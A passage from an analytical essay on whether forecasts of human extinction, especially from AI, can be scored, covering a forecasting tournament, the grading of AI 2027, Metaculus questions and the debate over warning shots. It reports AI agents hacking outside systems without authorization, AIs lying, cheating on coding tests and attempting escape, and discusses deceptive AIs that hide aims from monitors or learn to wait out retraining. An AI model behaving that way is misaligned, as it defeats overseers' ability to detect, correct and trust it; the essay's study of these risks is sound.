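| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these four results were independent, together they would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models explains all four, so the true ratio is much lower, perhaps closer to the ratio from any single result, which is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

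Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended recent trends, partly because many of the questions asked about unlikely events that did not occur. Assuming that nothing will change also means predicting human survival, and anyone alive to check that prediction will find it correct.

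The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of extinction. With only 38 questions, it might have missed a modest one. The larger problem is that people who were worried about AI and people who weren't made similar short-term forecasts. If Maria and a skeptic both give a 30 percent chance that AI will pass some exam next year, they will get the same score whatever happens.

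Karger and colleagues noticed that the people most worried about AI were extreme only in their long-range forecasts. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for a long time. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if both sides agreed about how fast AI was improving and disagreed about whether it would kill people.

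The errors about AI progress still matter to someone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress. Suppose she thought there was a 30 percent chance that anyone would build a superintelligent machine this century, and the benchmark results raise this to 90 percent. Her estimate of extinction by AI should triple. If she gives such a machine a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, her estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.9 percent, and if she gives it a 50 percent chance, her estimate rises from 15 to 45 percent. She can't use benchmark results to choose between the 1 percent and the 50 percent.

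The smallest estimates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, estimates of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would have affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had yet measured by how much. The Brier rule can't meaningfully distinguish between such small estimates, because survivors would give a penalty of almost zero to both 0.1 percent and one in a billion.

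### Grading AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast of AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AIs kill everyone. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, so it is fairer to score its parts separately.

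In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as they predicted. They had expected the best score on a well-known programming benchmark to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. They thought most of their descriptions of the AI industry had been accurate, although the race between companies was closer than they had expected.

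Lifland and Kokotajlo had placed the leap to superintelligence in 2027. At 65 percent of the pace they had forecast, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so they moved the leap to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Authors who grade their own forecasts have many choices to make. If Lifland and Kokotajlo had averaged their individual predictions instead of whole categories, the pace would have been 75 percent, mainly because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. They preferred the category average, which was less flattering. The low mark for how much AI speeds up research was also open to dispute. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, someone defending the grading replied that the mark mostly reflected a lower estimate of where things had stood at the start.

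The tournament's participants had expected too little progress from AI, but many 2025 forecasters expected too much. Survey respondents predicted a score of 88 percent on the same programming benchmark by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81 percent. Even a forecaster who predicts the scores correctly may be wrong about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide.

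In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo grade predictions about capabilities, money and the behavior of companies. Their February 2026 grades would have been the same whether the AI systems of 2030 were going to be harmless or deadly. A commenter on the LessWrong copy observed that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares human goals until something goes badly wrong.

### The break-ins of 2026

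AI companies disclosed that agents taking part in security tests in 2026 had broken into outside organizations' computer systems without authorization. Nobody died, but people who had warned for years that AI would escape human control might want to count these incidents as confirming their predictions.

People who forecast extinction should get credit only for predictions that somebody wrote down beforehand and that were specific enough to have turned out wrong. *AI 2027* partly meets this standard, because it predicted that the training used for programming and web browsing would also make a model a good hacker by late 2025. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this prediction in February 2026, they thought AI was already very good at helping human hackers but weren't sure how good it was on its own. The break-ins suggest that it was good enough to get into real systems, so the prediction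 about ability looks right, if perhaps somewhat early. The prediction did not cover whether agents would attack targets nobody had authorized.

The closest match may be a forecasting question that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2024. It resolves "yes" if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of over $5 million, after it seeks power in ways such as hacking, infiltrating key systems or copying itself. The break-ins were hacking, but a "yes" would also require showing that the agents were seeking power and not just overreaching in a test, and that the developers' response met the other conditions. Stopping a test may not count as disabling an AI. Because this was a question, not a prediction, any credit would go to the people who had given "yes" a high probability.

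Skeptics made predictions too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that gloating over the failure of *AI 2027* at Christmas 2027 wouldn't count without a public prediction, so it makes several. One is that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of that year, beyond the hype already around in 2025. The break-ins are some evidence against this prediction, but it doesn't define "scary", so two honest judges could disagree about whether it came true.

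The break-ins may be only weak evidence about extinction. Suppose they had a 90 percent chance of happening if AI is going to kill everyone and a 60 percent chance if it isn't, since capable agents and careless tests could produce break-ins either way. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, and someone who had put extinction by AI at 1 percent should raise that to about 1.5 percent. Someone who thought the break-ins very unlikely in a safe world should raise her estimate by more, but that judgment would be more credible if she had written it down as a number before 2026.

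## From lesser catastrophes to extinction

A forecaster can earn good scores on famines and benchmark results without ever having forecast anything like extinction. To use her record, we have to get from disasters that leave survivors to one that doesn't. The simplest way is to split the estimate in two:

chance of extinction = chance of a catastrophe × escalation chance

The *escalation chance* is the chance that a catastrophe, once it happens, goes on to kill everyone. Multiplying a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe this century by an escalation chance of 5 percent gives a 1 percent chance of extinction. This calculation assumes that extinction always follows a catastrophe, so it leaves out a slow decline such as universal infertility.

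Past warnings can help us estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because some of the disasters people warned about did happen. But they can't help us estimate the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, because every survivor's record contains zero cases of that, however likely it was.

### How far the records reach

Even the chance of a catastrophe is hard to estimate from the best records, because they cover only much smaller events. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 percent of humans within five years, which today would be more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed about 3 percent of humanity over six years, and the flu of 1918 and 1919 killed between 2 and 3 percent. Famine forecasts and health warnings mostly concern disasters much smaller than these.

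The Black Death may be the only event of the past thousand years large enough to count as a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave a catastrophe a 9 percent chance by 2100, or about one every 830 years, and the median expert gave it 20 percent, or about one every 350 years. If the danger had stayed constant, exactly one catastrophe in a thousand years would favor the superforecasters' estimate by about 2.2 to 1. But both groups worried mainly about weapons and machines that did not exist for most of that time.

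Surviving the Black Death is also weak evidence about escalation. If people may count their survival as evidence, one survived catastrophe favors an escalation chance of 0.11 over one of 0.30 by only about 1.3 to 1. Ten survived catastrophes would raise that ratio to 11 to 1, but if all ten were plagues, they would still be poor evidence about whether a war or a machine would escalate to extinction.

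### The tournament's estimates for 2100

Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, broke the tournament's estimates down by cause. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The last column of the table shows the median chance of extinction divided by the median chance of a catastrophe.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Rough escalation chance |
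|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| All causes, experts | 20% | 6% | 0.30 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.18 |
| AI, experts on AI | 12% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 0.02 |
| Engineered diseases, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Natural diseases, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.002 |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they thought extinction by AI about five times as likely as extinction by nuclear weapons. They put the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction roughly a hundred times higher for AI than for natural diseases. If they are even roughly right, a good record of warnings about epidemics can't be applied to AI, because the two dangers differ most in the step from catastrophe to extinction, for which there is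 no record.

The split also shows where the two groups disagree. The experts put the chance of extinction from all causes six times as high as the superforecasters did. They thought a catastrophe 2.2 times as likely and escalation 2.7 times as likely. They put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high, mostly because they thought an AI catastrophe 5.6 times as likely. Their escalation chance for AI was only 1.4 times as high. Survivors could therefore learn something about the AI dispute by watching for AI catastrophes, but a century without one would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

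The top fifth of superforecasters at predicting other people's answers, only 16 people, gave an AI catastrophe a 1.82 percent chance, close to the median for all superforecasters. But they gave extinction by AI a 0.088 percent chance, which implies an escalation chance of about 0.05, compared with 0.18 for all superforecasters. Reciprocal scoring therefore favors forecasters who differ from their colleagues mainly on the chance of escalation, which nobody can check.

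These ratios are only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 2, 10 and 20 percent, and the chance of extinction at 1.8, 0.1 and 18 percent. The medians are 10 and 1.8 percent, a ratio of 0.18, but two of the three think a catastrophe would have a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, and the other thinks it would have a 1 percent chance. The medians for separate causes also need not add up to the median for all causes. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.47 percent, less than half their median for all causes.

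The participants had no cases of escalation to study, so they argued about logistics. Some pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Others replied that it might kill them unintentionally, for example by lowering the Earth's temperature to suit itself, or that it would need to succeed only once.

Careful people can reach opposite conclusions from arguments like these. The superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear weapons was 7.4 times as likely as extinction by an engineered disease. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, thought engineered diseases were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's future. He counted permanent collapse as well as extinction and looked ahead to 2120 instead of 2100, but those differences seem too small to explain so large a reversal.

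The estimate for AI can also be split into the chance that powerful systems arrive and the chance that they cause extinction if they do. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor, or had transformed the world as much as that would. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. Survivors will be able to check whether such systems exist. But learning that they do would narrow the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, because the rest of the disagreement is about what the systems would do.

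### A longer chain on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, breaks the risk of disaster into steps. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks for the chance of a fall that size within any five years. For the other questions in the series, called Ragnarök, forecasters assume that such a catastrophe has happened and predict what would have caused it and whether it would go on to reduce the population by 95 percent or more.

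In October 2024, people answering Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* put the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent, and the chance that AI would be the cause if one happened at 37 percent. They put the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of people at 68 percent. Multiplying the three gives a 7.5 percent chance that AI will kill nearly everyone by 2100. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the first estimate had risen to 35 percent by late 2025, but the third had dropped to 30 percent. If the share for AI stayed at 37 percent, the combined chance fell by almost half, to 3.9 percent. No AI catastrophe had happened in between to test the 68 percent estimate. About 80 more people had answered the question, and some of the others may have changed their minds.

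About 1,800 forecasters have answered a separate question directly about extinction, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). In October 2025, their combined answer was 1 percent.

A few months earlier, the two approaches seemed to disagree widely. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, calculated that the Ragnarök answers implied a probability of either 12.16 or 3.66 percent for all causes together, depending on how Metaculus combined people's forecasts. The direct question stood at 0.3 percent. He concluded that he couldn't rely on any of the published estimates and trusted his own more.

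A commenter replied that the questions are about different outcomes. The Ragnarök series stops at a 95 percent fall in population, which would leave about 400 million people alive. Someone can consistently put the chance of such a fall at 3.5 percent and the chance of extinction at 0.5 percent if she thinks the survivors would die out about one time in seven.

Metaculus also has a question about this last step, although few people have answered it. An early copy of *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* gave 30 percent, with a range from 6.5 to 60 percent. By October 2025 the answer was 22 percent. Multiplying that by the 3.9 percent for AI gives about 0.9 percent, close to the direct answer of 1 percent. Dickens's lower figure would imply a 0.8 percent chance of extinction, and his higher figure would imply 2.7 percent, nine times the direct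 answer at the time. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from comparing near-extinction with extinction, but some of it was probably real.

Scoring may explain part of what remains. The direct question can be scored only if people survive, in which case zero is the best answer, and some forecasters have joked about giving low estimates for this reason. After a 10 percent fall in population, billions of people would still be alive to give a poor score to anyone who had called it impossible. The questions also drew different groups of forecasters, and only 413 people had answered the one about a 10 percent fall.

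A combined forecast can also hide wide disagreement. Metaculus asked forecasters, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The median of the 70 forecasts was 1 percent, but the mean was 13.2 percent, so a minority of forecasters must have given very high answers.

### Extending the line from past wars

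Researchers can also try to estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has seen from the sizes of those people have lived through. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did this for biological warfare. They relied on the finding that deaths in wars roughly follow a *power law*, in which the share of wars that kill more than x people is x raised to a fixed negative power. Data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 gave a power of −0.41. The share of wars that would kill more than five billion people is then:

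5,000,000,000^(−0.41) ≈ 0.0001

That is about one war in 10,000. The two researchers assumed that a new war would start every two years, as in the past, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars this deadly, and that a tenth of those would end humanity. This gives a yearly risk of about one in two million, or 0.005 percent a century.

Historical data support only part of this calculation. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, so five billion deaths is more than sixty times the largest case. Over that range, a small change in the power makes a large difference to the estimate. The researchers used −0.5 for terrorist attacks, and if they had used it for wars too, wars this deadly would be about 7.5 times rarer.

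A power law also has no upper limit. By the same formula, about 85 percent of the wars that killed more than five billion people would kill more than 7.5 billion, which was roughly everyone alive in 2017. Millett and Snyder-Beattie sensibly assumed that those wars had only a one in ten chance of escalating to extinction. But that number was a guess, and it couldn't have been estimated from a list of past wars.

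Asteroids suit this method much better, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often larger ones should happen. They can also use nuclear test data and physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. These estimates, based on measurement and theory, cover a global catastrophe but not extinction.

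*Don't Worry*, a blog post about the old belief that nuclear chain reactions were impossible, helps to explain the difference. Evidence from familiar conditions can be a good guide to unfamiliar ones if nobody can change the conditions, or if the results change smoothly. Neither was true of chain reactions, because physicists found ways to slow neutrons down and learned to make plutonium. Past asteroid impacts are a better guide on both counts, because human inventions don't affect how often asteroids hit Earth and larger ones do more damage. Past wars are a worse guide because weapons change. A war fought with the weapons of 1820 could hardly have killed five billion people, even if that many had been alive.

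### A disaster with no smaller version

Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones assumes that both are the same kind of event. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares deny this for AI. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

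Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine able to kill everyone would also be too clever to make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any earlier AI disaster would almost have to come from a much weaker system, such as one that helped a terrorist make a disease. People might then draw the wrong lesson, for example that they need smarter AI to defend against terrorists. In the formula, Yudkowsky and Soares put the escalation chance for a superintelligent AI that turns on humanity very close to 1. They would not accept a list of lesser AI disasters as a reference set for it.

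Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator. Making him the pretend dictator of a town is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, which gives him a reason to behave that he wouldn't have if he controlled an army. Similarly, developers can test an AI safely only while it is too weak to win, but they need to know how it would behave once it was strong enough.

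A critic answered this in the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a LessWrong post. The critic argued that, in practice, nobody will promote Bob from pretend dictator to real dictator in one step. AI systems will do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager, and people will use each generation in the real world. For disaster to come without warning, every generation would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The critic expected to see failures that grew in size. People could still explain them all away and end up in a very bad place, but they would have had "many shots and missed them all."

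*AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar point about how organizations adopt machines. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of something important. An AI that only pretended to behave would not be caught this way, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They expect developers to detect it by examining the system's internals and by using other AIs to look for it.

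How reassuring this is depends on whether the opportunities to catch a deceptive AI are independent. Suppose ten generations of AI have hidden aims, and testers have a 30 percent chance of catching each one. If the tests are independent, all ten will escape notice about 3 percent of the time. But if all ten use the same trick, and testers have a 30 percent chance of knowing how to spot it, all ten will escape notice 70 percent of the time.

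Other commenters raised a problem that more tests can't solve. Developers who catch an AI scheming can retrain it until they see no more scheming, but they won't know whether they removed the aim or only taught the AI to wait. One commenter pointed out that the monitoring gets its final test only when an AI really can take over, and nobody can repeat that test after a failure. Another thought the difference between conditions before and after that point might not matter much, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the difference as proof of disaster, but it doesn't show that AI is like most machines.

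The book also compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is. *A non-review* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest that the world is like this. But the lower rungs would feel the same whether or not the top one would explode, so climbing safely until now is almost no evidence either way.

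The break-ins of 2026 don't settle the matter. The critic expected visible failures by AI systems too weak to take over the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares also expected weak systems to misbehave. In 2025 their page already listed AIs that had lied, cheated on programming problems and tried to escape during laboratory tests. Both sides would have given such incidents a high probability, so the likelihood ratio between their views is close to 1. If the failures become rarer as AI improves, that will also be hard to interpret, because the systems may have been fixed or may have become better at hiding their misbehavior.

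The tournament's AI experts seem to have rejected the all-or-nothing picture. Their median forecasts imply roughly a 9 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that stops short of extinction, three times the chance they gave to extinction by AI. But that 9 percent may include disasters in which people misuse AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of those without changing their view of superintelligent AI. Lawfare's review of the book leaves open whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity and what would happen before the first superhuman system.

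### Doing without a reference set

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can turn these arguments into a useful number. With no suitable past cases and no accepted theory, forecasters of extinction by AI have to rely on personal judgment, which varies widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12 percent or higher, while the lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes another survey, in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in 10.

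Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past scores can't show whose judgment to trust, because errors about rare events barely affect them. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, so she hugely exaggerates the probability of the rarest events. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts, scored by the Brier rule, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster had the better score. A logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would still require about a hundred million.

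The numbers are so large because the forecasters differ on only 1 percent of events, and only slightly on those. Their scores also depend heavily on luck, since one may get easier events than the other. Giving both the same events removes most of that luck. By a similar calculation, roughly a hundred thousand shared forecasts would then be enough, or about a thousand if every event had a true chance below 1 percent. A contest about rare disasters that leave survivors could conceivably be that large. It could identify people who exaggerate rare dangers in general, but it couldn't test whether they were right about AI.

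Some researchers prefer a poor reference set to none. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff grants that superhuman AI is unprecedented but still collects possible reference sets, because some people consider them the best starting point for a forecast. Such a collection can at least show how much a forecast depends on the choice of set, but anyone who uses it will still have to estimate separately the chance that a lesser catastrophe leads to extinction.

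Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to predict nearer-term outcomes, such as AI's effect on jobs or military spending on it. They want governments to favor policies that would help whether the risk of extinction is high or negligible. Their main proposal is *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm. They recommend early warning systems, mandatory reports of AI failures and legal protection for whistleblowers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also recommends helping hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software, and improving the screening of synthetic biology orders. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose strict limits on who may have powerful AI because they think such limits would depend on a single barrier that a cheaper way of training models could break.

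Many of these measures would be worth having on either view, but the choice between resilience and limits depends on how likely a lesser catastrophe is to escalate to extinction, because preparing for recovery helps only if some people survive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some of their proposals, such as the open release of AI models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the evidence for changing course may come too late.

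A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how the two could be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the danger if every estimate of the danger was so unreliable. According to the essay, only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for a government deciding what it may impose on its citizens, but it gives no reason to think the chance of escalation is low.
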